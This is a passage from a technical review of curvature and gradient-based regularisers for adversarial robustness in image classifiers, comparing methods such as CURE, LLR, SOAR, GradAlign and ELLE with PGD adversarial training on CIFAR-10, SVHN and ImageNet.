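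The flatter surface also made single-step attacks nearly as effective as multi-step ones. At 4/255, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20, while the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20.

To link curvature to robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumed that a quadratic formula describes the loss near the image, and that an attack succeeds when the loss reaches a threshold t. Let c = t − L(x) be the gap the attacker has to close, g the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A perturbation of ℓ2 length α can raise the loss by at most α‖g‖ + ½να². Setting this equal to c gives a lower limit on the smallest successful perturbation r*:

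‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the limit is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. A gradient-norm penalty would have the same value in all three cases because the gradient norm at the image is the same.

The matching upper limit replaces ‖g‖ with |g·u|, where u is the direction of greatest curvature. The two limits are equal when the gradient g points along u. On 1,000 test images, the average cosine between g and u was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The gradient is therefore a good guide to the direction of greatest curvature.

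### How CURE works

The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has over nine million entries, so CURE never computes it. It needs only the product of the Hessian H with a direction z, which two gradients can approximate:

Hz ≈ ( ∇ₓL(x + h·z) − ∇ₓL(x) ) / h

Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random directions would give the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That takes many gradients, and most directions have almost no curvature, so CURE uses one direction that is likely to have a lot. For each training image, the method works as follows:

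1. Compute the loss gradient at the clean image.
2. Take the sign of each entry and scale the result to length 1. This is z.
3. Move to x + h·z and compute the gradient there.
4. Add γ · ‖∇ₓL(x + h·z) − ∇ₓL(x)‖² to the clean loss, where γ is the penalty weight, and update the weights.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues preferred the sign of the gradient for z because they were testing against ℓ∞ attacks, but the raw gradient gave almost identical results. They fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The weight γ was 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for the larger WideResNet-28-10.

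A step of h = 1.5 is long. On pixel values from 0 to 1, it moves each value by about 6.9/255, which is close to the test budget and 15 times as far as the best step in Finlay and Oberman's gradient-norm penalty. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their pixel values as running from 0 to 255, but the step would be negligible on that scale, so they probably meant 0 to 1. They chose a finite step because the exact second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere, so a step can measure the bending only if it crosses a kink.

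CURE's long step also guards against networks lowering their penalty just by becoming more confident. In the earlier example, networks A and B are equally robust, but B is far more confident. The largest exact curvature at the clean image is 1.51 for A and 0.035 for B, so a penalty on exact curvature would favour B. CURE's step moves B's image well past the decision boundary, where the gradient is large, so B's penalty is about 768.

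### CURE's results

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with PGD-20 at 8/255 as the attack.

| Network | Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2 | 36.3 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CURE | 83.1 | 41.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |

CURE's robust accuracy is 7.4 points below PGD training's on the smaller network and 4.4 points below on the larger one. The larger PGD-trained network's figures come from Mądry and colleagues, so the two larger networks didn't share a training setup. On SVHN, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 91.1% clean accuracy and 28.4% robust accuracy against PGD-10 at 12/255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare this with 93% clean and 33% robust accuracy for adversarial training, numbers they took from another paper.

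The CURE paper suggests that the remaining gap may come from effects of higher order than curvature or from a poor choice of γ and h. It argues that the result shows lower curvature causes robustness and isn't just a by-product of adversarial training. The experiment supports this for most of the robustness, because CURE never trains the network to classify attacked images.

Two tests on the wide network gave no sign of gradient masking. Increasing the PGD attack from 20 steps to 40 or 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points, so the gradient-based attack was stronger, as expected when gradients aren't masked. But PGD with the cross-entropy loss can miss adversarial examples that an attack on the logits finds, and CURE's main test didn't include such an attack.

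### Penalising the Hessian of the margin

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, removed the assumption that the loss is quadratic. They worked with the margin f, the score of the predicted class minus that of another class. A successful perturbation must have length at least

max over R > 0 of min( R, f(x) / ( ‖∇f(x)‖ + ½R·K ) )

where K is the largest curvature of f anywhere within distance R of the image. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best R solves the same quadratic equation as before, with f(x) as the gap and K as the curvature. The difference is that K covers the whole neighbourhood, which makes the bound exact but impossible to compute. For training, Mustafa and colleagues used the curvature at the image itself, which brings the quadratic assumption back.

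This penalty adds the norm of the margin's gradient to the largest factor by which the margin's Hessian stretches any direction. Ten steps of gradient ascent find that direction, separately for each wrong class. With ten classes, nine are wrong, so each weight update takes 90 Hessian-vector products per image, each needing about as much compute as a backward pass. PGD-10 training needs ten gradients per image for its attack, so this penalty doesn't save compute.

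Mustafa and colleagues tested their Hessian penalty on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. They ran the attack with both a cross-entropy loss and a margin loss, and kept the lower accuracy. The perturbation sizes are presumably ℓ2 lengths, because they go above 4.0 and pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, all methods did well up to 4.0, and beyond that the Hessian penalty beat a penalty on the margin's gradient alone. On Fashion-MNIST, the Hessian penalty also beat the gradient penalty, but it was less robust than adversarial training up to 4.0. They call the experiments preliminary and didn't run AutoAttack.

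### SOAR, which AutoAttack broke

Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, penalised slope and curvature together. They expanded the loss to second order and looked for an upper limit on the expansion inside the budget. Finding the exact maximum under an ℓ∞ budget is computationally intractable, so they enlarged the budget to the ℓ2 ball that contains it. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that ball has radius 1.74. They then put the gradient and the Hessian into a single matrix M and estimated its size with a random vector z:

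R = ½(dε² + 1) · ‖Mz‖₂

where d = 3,072 is the number of pixel values. CURE's finite difference replaces the Hessian product inside Mz.

The bound is loose. On a network trained with SOAR, a PGD attack raised the loss to 7.0 inside the ℓ∞ budget and to 20.15 inside the larger ball. The derivation also has a small error, because the average length of Mz can be up to a fifth lower than the matrix norm it is supposed to equal.

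The more serious difficulty was that a network could shrink the penalty by becoming more confident. In a linear two-class model with predicted probability p, the curvature term is proportional to p(1 − p), so it vanishes along with the slope term when the network is confident and correct. When Ma and colleagues evaluated the penalty at the clean image, they got networks with an average confidence of 99.99% that black-box attacks could fool. They therefore moved each image first, with random noise and one signed gradient step, both within half the perturbation budget, and computed the loss and the penalty at the moved image. Because SOAR trains on attacked images, it is strictly speaking a hybrid objective.

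The table gives their CIFAR-10 results on ResNet-10, averaged over three training runs. The attacks are at 8/255, and the last four columns are the individual attacks in AutoAttack. The gradient-norm penalty is the first-order version of SOAR and uses the same starting step.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 adversarial training | 80.64 | 42.86 | 41.57 | 38.99 | 39.68 | 47.84 |
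| TRADES | 75.61 | 45.38 | 44.69 | 40.27 | 40.64 | 46.16 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 65.84 | 32.28 | 31.15 | 27.56 | 27.92 | 35.92 |
| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 53.40 | 18.25 | 20.22 | 35.94 |

SOAR's accuracy is 13.2 points higher than adversarial training's under PGD-20 and 7.3 points higher on clean data. But it is 20.7 points lower under targeted APGD, which limits SOAR's accuracy under the full ensemble to at most 18.25%. The simpler gradient-norm penalty does about nine points better than SOAR here.

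Square Attack lowered SOAR's accuracy to 35.94%, while PGD with 1,000 steps lowered it only to 54.69%, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. SOAR's average confidence on clean images was 97.71%, compared with 70.33% for adversarial training. This high confidence is consistent with both cross-entropy attacks being weak against SOAR.

Ma and colleagues offered three explanations: SOAR had overfitted to cross-entropy attacks, it relied partly on gradient masking, or the second-order approximation was too inaccurate at this budget. To support the third, they noted that SOAR did better at 4/255, where it kept 52.64% accuracy under targeted APGD. Adversarial training kept 60.11%. They also argued that masking couldn't be the only cause, since two gradient-free attacks failed to reduce accuracy to zero. However, SOAR was less robust to Square Attack than the adversarially trained network.

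The random vector may explain why SOAR, unlike CURE, didn't protect against overconfidence. In network B, a step of length 1.5 along the signed gradient changes the score by about 42, enough to flip the prediction. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the score by less than 1, so the gradient hardly changes and the penalty stays small.

### Penalising the error of the straight line

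In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) first trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of PGD. They measured γ, the largest error of a linear approximation to the loss within the perturbation budget. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was 0.0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Training against a weak attack had produced a jagged loss surface on which that attack failed.

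Their local-linearity regulariser (LLR) therefore penalises γ itself. The training loss is the clean loss, with a weight of its own, plus

λ · γ(x) + μ · |δ*·∇ₓL(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the straight line is furthest from the true loss. Finding δ* takes a search like PGD. It starts from a random point in the budget and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the error, which comes from the gradient difference ∇ₓL(x + δ) − ∇ₓL(x). CURE penalises the size of the same difference after a single step.

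This puts LLR between a penalty and adversarial training. Like adversarial training, it evaluates the loss away from the clean image, so it can detect a steep rise there. But it searches for the point where the linear approximation is worst, not where the loss is highest. Qin and colleagues used two search steps on ImageNet at 4/255, but 10 or 15 on CIFAR-10, as many as in ordinary PGD training.

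A penalty on γ alone would miss a steep linear loss, but Qin and colleagues showed that cross-entropy mostly rules this case out, because it curves wherever the network is reasonably sure of the right answer. If p is the probability of the correct class and e the error of a quadratic model of the loss, then

|δ·∇ₓL(x)| ≤ √( 2(γ + |e|) / p )

For network A at 8/255, the left side of the bound is at most 1.30 and the right side is about 2.5. The bound loosens as p approaches zero because cross-entropy is then almost linear. The experiments partly support this analysis. Removing the slope term lowered robust accuracy only from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10, but from 47.00% to 41.30% on ImageNet.

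### LLR against PGD training

Qin and colleagues used stronger attacks than most earlier penalty studies. Their multi-targeted attack takes each wrong class in turn and uses 200 steps and 20 restarts to maximize the difference between that class's logit and the correct class's logit. It is similar in design to the targeted APGD attack that broke SOAR. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for four WideResNet-40-8 networks, all of which they trained themselves with softplus activations.

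| Training method | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.27 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| CURE | 84.45 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

LLR is 3.0 points ahead of PGD training and 2.3 points ahead of TRADES under the strongest attack. PGD training is slightly ahead under the untargeted attack, so the ranking depends on the attack. The published TRADES network, which has a different architecture, kept 52.58% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, so LLR only matched the best earlier result on CIFAR-10.

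The table is also the best evidence on CURE from the period. CURE trails PGD training by 4.3 points here and by 3.4 on a smaller WideResNet. Both gaps are about as large as the original one on WideResNet-28-10, even though they were measured under a much stronger attack. A published CURE network lost only 2.2 points when the attack changed from a 20-step signed-gradient attack to the multi-targeted one. CURE therefore doesn't seem to have SOAR's weakness.

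Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet and compared them with 30-step adversarial training, with and without extra layers that denoise the network's internal signals. The attack was untargeted because targeting all 1,000 classes would have taken days on 50 GPUs.

| Budget | Training method | Search steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | PGD adversarial training | 30 | 69.2 | 39.7 |
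| 4/255 | PGD with denoising layers | 30 | 69.7 | 38.9 |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7 | 47.0 |
| 16/255 | PGD adversarial training | 30 | 64.1 | 6.3 |
| 16/255 | PGD with denoising layers | 30 | 66.8 | 7.5 |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2 | 6.1 |

At 4/255, LLR's robust accuracy was 7.3 points higher than PGD training's, and its clean accuracy was also higher. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, although a PGD baseline with fewer attack steps would have reduced that difference. The test used 1,000 images, which gives a sampling uncertainty of about 3 points, so the lead in robust accuracy is probably real. It may be larger under a multi-targeted attack, which tries every class, since switching to that attack on CIFAR-10 reduced the PGD-trained networks' accuracy more than LLR's. At 16/255, LLR's clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower than plain PGD training's, and it was no more robust.

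LLR's advantage over PGD training is clearest when the search uses very few steps. With two steps and no slope term, LLR kept 44.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the multi-targeted attack, while PGD-2 training kept 0.00%. With one step, LLR kept only 1.60%. The later methods GradAlign and ELLE add related terms to single-step adversarial training to prevent the same collapse in accuracy.

The CURE and LLR papers predate AutoAttack, but other researchers have since re-evaluated networks from both for leaderboards. Ma and colleagues reported that they couldn't reproduce the results of either method. Qin and colleagues trained a CURE network that did better than the published one they tested, so these penalties seem to depend heavily on training details.

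### Lowering curvature through the architecture

A network's designer can also reduce curvature by choosing a different activation function. For a network with one hidden layer, weights W₁ and w₂, and activation σ, the Hessian of the output with respect to the input is

H = W₁ᵀ · diag( σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂ ) · W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every entry of H is proportional to σ″, the activation's second derivative, so a flatter activation should give a flatter network.

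Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, using ResNet-18 with PGD-10 adversarial training at 8/255. They studied robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The test columns use a PGD-20 attack with five restarts, and the best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on a separate validation set.

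| Activation | Largest σ″ | Training images, final | Test images, final | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27 | 47.21 | 50.31 |
| ReLU | unbounded | 82.46 | 49.25 | 51.06 |
| GeLU | 0.8 | 65.45 | 49.31 | 50.15 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15 | 48.91 | 49.41 |

Networks with flatter activations overfitted much less, but on CIFAR-10 they didn't reach higher robust accuracy than ReLU at its best checkpoint. On CIFAR-100, the final SiLU network had 24.29% robust accuracy against ReLU's 18.81%, but their best checkpoints were about equal. The main benefit is therefore that training can run to the end without early stopping. LeakyReLU also reduced overfitting, and it has a kink like ReLU but a smaller change of slope, so the activation doesn't need to be smooth.

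Srinivas and colleagues extended the idea to the whole network in 2022 with low-curvature networks, which limit the slope and curvature of each layer through the design of the activation and normalisation layers. They reported better robustness than ordinary networks have without adversarial training, but this is much easier than matching PGD training.

Too little activation curvature also lowers robust accuracy. Singla and colleagues varied the sharpness of x · sigmoid(βx), which is SiLU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Final robust accuracy rose from 45.24% at β = 0.5 to 50.63% at β = 10. The largest second derivative of this function is β/2, so it is 5 at their best setting, which is within the range of 4 to 10 that Yu and colleagues later found to be best under AutoAttack.

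Yu and colleagues also tested this function. With its largest second derivative set to 7, a ResNet-18 reached 54.79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for SiLU. Clean accuracy was 87.24%, compared with 85.23% for ReLU. These gains are large for a change of activation, but choosing the best of many single runs by robust accuracy would inflate them somewhat.

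CURE penalises how sharply the loss bends as the image changes, whereas they measured how sharply it bends as the network's weights change. They found the curvature with respect to the weights lowest in the same range of second derivatives. An activation with the right curvature can add a few points to adversarial training, but neither their study nor that of Singla and colleagues shows that it can replace the attack, because both report robust accuracy only for adversarially trained networks.

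## Do hybrid objectives beat adversarial training alone?

A hybrid objective adds a sensitivity penalty to the adversarial training loss. Some researchers have used one to improve the robust accuracy of multi-step training, but the gains they measured are a fraction of a point, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. Others have used one to keep single-step training from collapsing. This usually works, but the resulting networks are still two to three points less accurate under attack than networks trained with PGD-10 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the gap is wider at larger budgets.

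### Adding a penalty to multi-step training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried their gradient-norm penalty on inputs other than clean images. They fine-tuned the Swin-B they had trained with PGD-3 for one epoch, applying the penalised loss to PGD-3 images. They also fine-tuned the Swin-B trained with the penalty on clean images for ten epochs, using images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4/255.

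| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on clean images | 77.76 | 51.66 |
| Penalty on noisy images | 77.84 | 52.04 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20 | 56.12 |
| Penalty on PGD-3 images | 76.62 | 56.49 |

In the hybrid, PGD-3 finds a nearby image with a high loss, and the penalty flattens the loss around that image, which should leave a stronger attack less to gain by going further. The combination added 0.37 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 0.58 points. A heavier penalty on clean images traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy at a similar rate, so the hybrid may have moved the network along the usual trade-off without improving on it. With the weights that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used, the penalised loss approximates the worst loss within 6/255 of the attacked image. That image can itself lie 4/255 from the clean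 one, so the hybrid probably trains the network against larger perturbations than the test uses.

The experiment also has no control in which the PGD-3 network is fine-tuned for the same extra epoch without the penalty, so the extra epoch alone could explain part of the gain. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs either. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) gives a rough idea of that spread. It reports two five-run averages of robust accuracy, 50.04% and 50.48%, for what appears to be the same PGD-10 training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The difference of 0.44 points is larger than the hybrid's whole gain, although the dataset, network and attack are different.

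The noisy images gave a slightly better result, a gain of 0.38 points with no loss of clean accuracy. But this experiment also lacks a control with ten more epochs on clean images, and the network is still 4.08 points behind PGD-3 training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran a better-controlled test by adding their own penalty, GradAlign, to PGD-2 training. GradAlign (explained below) encourages the input gradient to keep the same direction throughout the perturbation budget. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over five runs, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Each network was tested at the same budget it was trained with.

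| Dataset and budget | PGD-2 | PGD-2 with GradAlign | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.43 ± 0.40 | 47.76 ± 0.77 | 50.04 ± 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 9.92 ± 14.00 | 29.80 ± 0.42 | 33.24 ± 0.52 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 47.28 ± 0.26 | 47.02 ± 0.83 | 52.08 ± 0.49 |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 14.30 ± 13.34 | 31.26 ± 0.24 | 38.32 ± 0.38 |

At 8/255, where PGD-2 training was stable, the penalty did not help on either dataset. At the larger budgets, some PGD-2 runs collapsed without the penalty, and adding it prevented the collapse. But training with ten attack steps and no penalty gave the best result in all four rows.

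Multi-step training probably leaves little for a penalty to correct. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how far the loss departs from linear during training and found that PGD-10 kept it close to linear without a penalty.

There is little evidence on combining Jacobian penalties with PGD training or TRADES. Wu and Li note that researchers have developed adversarial training and Jacobian penalties separately. The earlier Jacobian hybrids used FGSM or older forms of adversarial training, and their original evaluations didn't include AutoAttack. This matters because a stronger attack can erase an apparent gain, as when SOAR's large lead over PGD-10 training disappeared under targeted APGD.

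### How single-step training collapses

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained Swin-B for 100 epochs with FGSM from a random starting point. Its robust accuracy collapsed at epoch 43. Just before that, its accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.8 points below that of the network trained with the gradient-norm penalty. At epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under PGD-100. The gradient-norm run never collapsed. It used only clean images, so the network had no particular attack to fit.

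Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the same failure in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at the clean image and at a random point in the perturbation budget. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the two gradients went from nearly parallel to nearly perpendicular.

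FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation when the gradient is constant throughout the perturbation budget. When gradient alignment is near zero, the gradient at the clean image gives almost no information about where the loss is high a short distance away, so FGSM produces weak perturbations. The network then trains on these easy images and reaches a misleadingly low training loss.

A network with a single convolutional layer of four filters collapsed in the same way when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it at 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise so strongly that even small random noise switched on many of its ReLU units. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

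An earlier remedy by Wong, Rice and Kolter started the FGSM step from a random point. They thought this worked by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler explanation, that a random start shortens the final perturbation on average, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate. With Wong and colleagues' recommended step of 1.25ε, the average perturbation at ε = 8/255 is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM with that smaller step reached 45.35% accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step. The random start failed at ε = 10/255, where accuracy without early stopping was 0%.

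Experiments on a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggest that keeping the loss close to linear is sufficient but not necessary to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

### GradAlign

GradAlign penalises the loss of alignment directly:

R = 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

where η is a random perturbation with every entry drawn evenly between −ε and ε. Each training step works as follows:

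1. Compute the loss gradient at the clean image, and use its sign to make the FGSM image.
2. Draw η and compute the gradient at x + η.
3. Add λR to the loss on the FGSM image, where λ is the penalty weight.
4. Update the weights, using double backpropagation for the penalty.

Step 4 makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

The GradAlign penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, not their size. In the earlier example networks A and B, the score is linear in the image, so the loss gradient always points along the same line. The penalty is therefore zero for both, although their local-linearity errors are large. GradAlign would be a poor defence on its own, since neither network is robust at 8/255. It is enough in a hybrid because FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for both networks, and training on the resulting images provides the robustness.

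Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this reasoning by adding other penalties to FGSM training. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under their 50-step attack was 46.69% with a squared gradient-norm penalty, 47.25% with CURE and 47.58% with GradAlign. All three prevented the collapse, and the differences are small. At 16/255, accuracy was 13.64% with the gradient-norm penalty (with a standard deviation of 11.2 points across runs), 25.38% with CURE and 28.88% with GradAlign.

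The CURE result also indicates that the attacked images contribute substantially to robustness. CURE alone had 36.3% accuracy on a ResNet-18 under the weaker PGD-20 attack. Adding FGSM images raised this to 47.25% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The training schedules differ, but the 11-point gain is far larger than any gain from adding a penalty to multi-step training.

### ELLE

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed ELLE to avoid double backpropagation. It uses only loss values, and penalises the linearity error that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured on their finished Swin-B networks:

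R = ( L(x_c) − (1 − α)·L(x_a) − α·L(x_b) )², with x_c = (1 − α)·x_a + α·x_b

At each training step, ELLE makes an FGSM image, then draws two random points x_a and x_b inside the budget and a random α between 0 and 1. It evaluates the loss at these two points and at x_c, and adds λR to the loss on the FGSM image. For a smooth loss, the quantity inside the brackets is approximately the curvature along the line from x_a to x_b, multiplied by −α(1 − α)/2, so ELLE is close to a curvature penalty. It uses more memory than plain FGSM because the network processes three extra points per image, but training took 6.29 minutes, compared with 5.06 for plain FGSM and 15.89 for GradAlign.

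An adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. λ starts at 0 and jumps to its maximum when R rises more than two standard deviations above its average so far. At every other step, λ shrinks by a constant factor. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ELLE-A raised AutoAttack accuracy from 42.78% to 44.32%.

The best penalty weights were between 4,000 and 20,000. Network A helps explain why they look so large. A random point inside the 8/255 budget typically changes its score by about 0.05, while the worst perturbation changes it by 4.8. Over a change as small as 0.05, the loss is almost perfectly linear, and R averages only about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

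This also means that ELLE hardly tests the directions that an attack would use. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks on SVHN with the penalty, and accuracy under PGD-20 at 12/255 was 5.07% without FGSM images and 32.17% with them. They ran each method only once, but the gap is large, and they concluded that a penalty needs information about the adversarial direction.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes a related hybrid that combines a penalty on linear approximation error with a rescaled attack step.

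### AutoAttack results by budget

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of perturbation budgets and tested each with AutoAttack at the budget used to train it. The table gives averages over three runs. N-FGSM is a single-step method that uses no penalty and adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step.

| Budget | GradAlign | ELLE-A | N-FGSM | N-FGSM with ELLE-A | PGD-10 |
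|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 78.94 | 78.71 | 79.05 | 78.64 | 78.85 |
| 4/255 | 65.89 | 65.64 | 66.00 | 65.83 | 66.55 |
| 8/255 | 44.66 | 44.32 | 44.81 | 45.05 | 46.95 |
| 12/255 | 28.63 | 28.17 | 30.56 | 30.61 | 33.55 |
| 16/255 | 17.46 | 18.03 | 20.59 | 20.48 | 24.77 |
| 20/255 | 11.57 | 14.80 | 13.30 | 12.88 | 13.55 |

At 2/255, the differences between the methods are within run-to-run variation. At 8/255, PGD-10 is 2.29 points ahead of GradAlign and 2.63 ahead of ELLE-A. These gaps are too large to be noise, since the standard deviations are at most 0.21 points. They grow to 7.31 and 6.74 points at 16/255. The order reverses at 20/255 because the PGD-10 runs were unstable, with a standard deviation of 7.11 points. PGD-10 is ahead again at 22/255 and 24/255, but every method is close to the 10% accuracy of random guessing.

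A heavier penalty may partly explain the widening gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised GradAlign's weight from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2 at 16/255 to prevent the collapse. They also found that accuracy slowly declines as the weight rises past its best value, because the penalty constrains the network too much.

N-FGSM, which uses no penalty, matches or beats both penalties up to 16/255. Another penalty-free method, from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), reached 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on a WideResNet-28-10. Single-step training can therefore be stabilised without a penalty, and penalties aren't the most accurate option at ordinary perturbation budgets.

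Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy from 44.81% to 45.05% at 8/255, which is within the variation between runs. The gains were clear where N-FGSM was failing. At 26/255 on a WideResNet-28-10, some N-FGSM runs collapsed and N-FGSM averaged 3.31%, compared with 12.22% with ELLE-A added and 14.61% for PGD-10. On SVHN at 12/255, ELLE-A raised N-FGSM from 21.18% to 26.35%, still below PGD-10's 32.98%.

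SVHN is generally harder for single-step methods. At 8/255, PGD-10 training reached 53.00% accuracy under AutoAttack and ELLE-A reached 42.55%, a gap four times as large as on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, the penalties made little difference because plain FGSM training often didn't collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-50 had 30.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 with FGSM alone and 30.5% with GradAlign. At 8/255, where FGSM did collapse, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 13.32% for N-FGSM and 14.58% with ELLE-A added. This gain is uncertain because the standard deviations are over one point. Clean accuracy also fell from 43.29% to 38.04%. Both groups used short training schedules. The Swin-B run that collapsed at epoch 43 suggests a penalty could be more useful with a longer schedule, but neither group tested its penalty on a transformer.

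### Tests by other groups

GradAlign has had the most informative independent test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported 44.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues got a similar 44.66% when they trained it themselves. At 16/255, the original figure was 20.56% and the new one was 17.46%, with a standard deviation of 1.71 points. Clean accuracy at that radius averaged 44.35% in the new runs, with a standard deviation of 15.32 points, compared with 58.46% and 0.22 points in the original, so at least one of the new runs probably failed.

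The choice of penalty weight may explain some of this difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose their weights for 8/255 and 16/255 by test-set accuracy, which slightly favours their results. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found GradAlign hard to tune at large budgets. At 26/255, only one of the seven weights they tried avoided the collapse and trained a network that did better than guessing.

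On SVHN at 8/255, their three GradAlign runs averaged 27.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 19.63 points. One collapsed run and two runs at about 42% would give these figures. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in five runs at 8/255 and reported 42.08% accuracy under their PGD attack.

The two groups also report different results for long training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse with GradAlign at 8/255 in runs of up to 200 epochs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that GradAlign with its default weights collapsed at 8/255, 16/255 and 18/255 on a different 200-epoch schedule. ELLE didn't collapse on that schedule at any budget they tried, up to 26/255.

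Two groups that did not design CURE have also tested it combined with FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it 3.5 points behind GradAlign at 16/255, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues found it 0.8 points ahead, with 18.25% under AutoAttack. The second comparison includes the unstable GradAlign runs, so it doesn't establish that CURE is better. Both groups found that CURE with FGSM prevents the collapse.

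The figures for ELLE and for the Swin-B hybrid come from the groups that designed them.

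## How much compute does each point of robust accuracy cost?

The main argument for sensitivity penalties is that they save compute. On Swin-B, training with the gradient-norm penalty takes 37% less time per batch than PGD-3 training, but robust accuracy is 4.54 points lower. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. Single-step adversarial training, for example, needs fewer network passes than the penalty and has produced more robust networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

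### Counting network passes

A network pass is one forward or backward run of a batch through the network. Ordinary training takes 2 passes per weight update, a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the weights. Each step of a PGD attack adds a forward and a backward pass, so training with a K-step attack (PGD-K) takes 2(K + 1) passes per update. That is 4 passes for single-step training, 8 for PGD-3, 16 for PGD-7 and 22 for PGD-10.

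TRADES with ten attack steps takes slightly more passes than PGD-10 training because it also trains on the clean image. The attack takes 20 passes, and the weight update takes a forward and a backward pass on both the clean and the attacked batch, for a total of 24. Recomputing the clean prediction at every attack step adds as many as ten more forward passes.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count 5 passes for the gradient-norm penalty with double backpropagation. A forward and a backward pass compute the input gradient, and the weight update then differentiates through both. Differentiating through the forward pass takes one pass, as in ordinary training. Differentiating through the backward pass counts as two, because each operation in it combines a gradient from the layer above with a stored value or weight, and the derivative has to flow back to both. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. Counting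 the last step as two passes is a rough estimate, but measured times support it.

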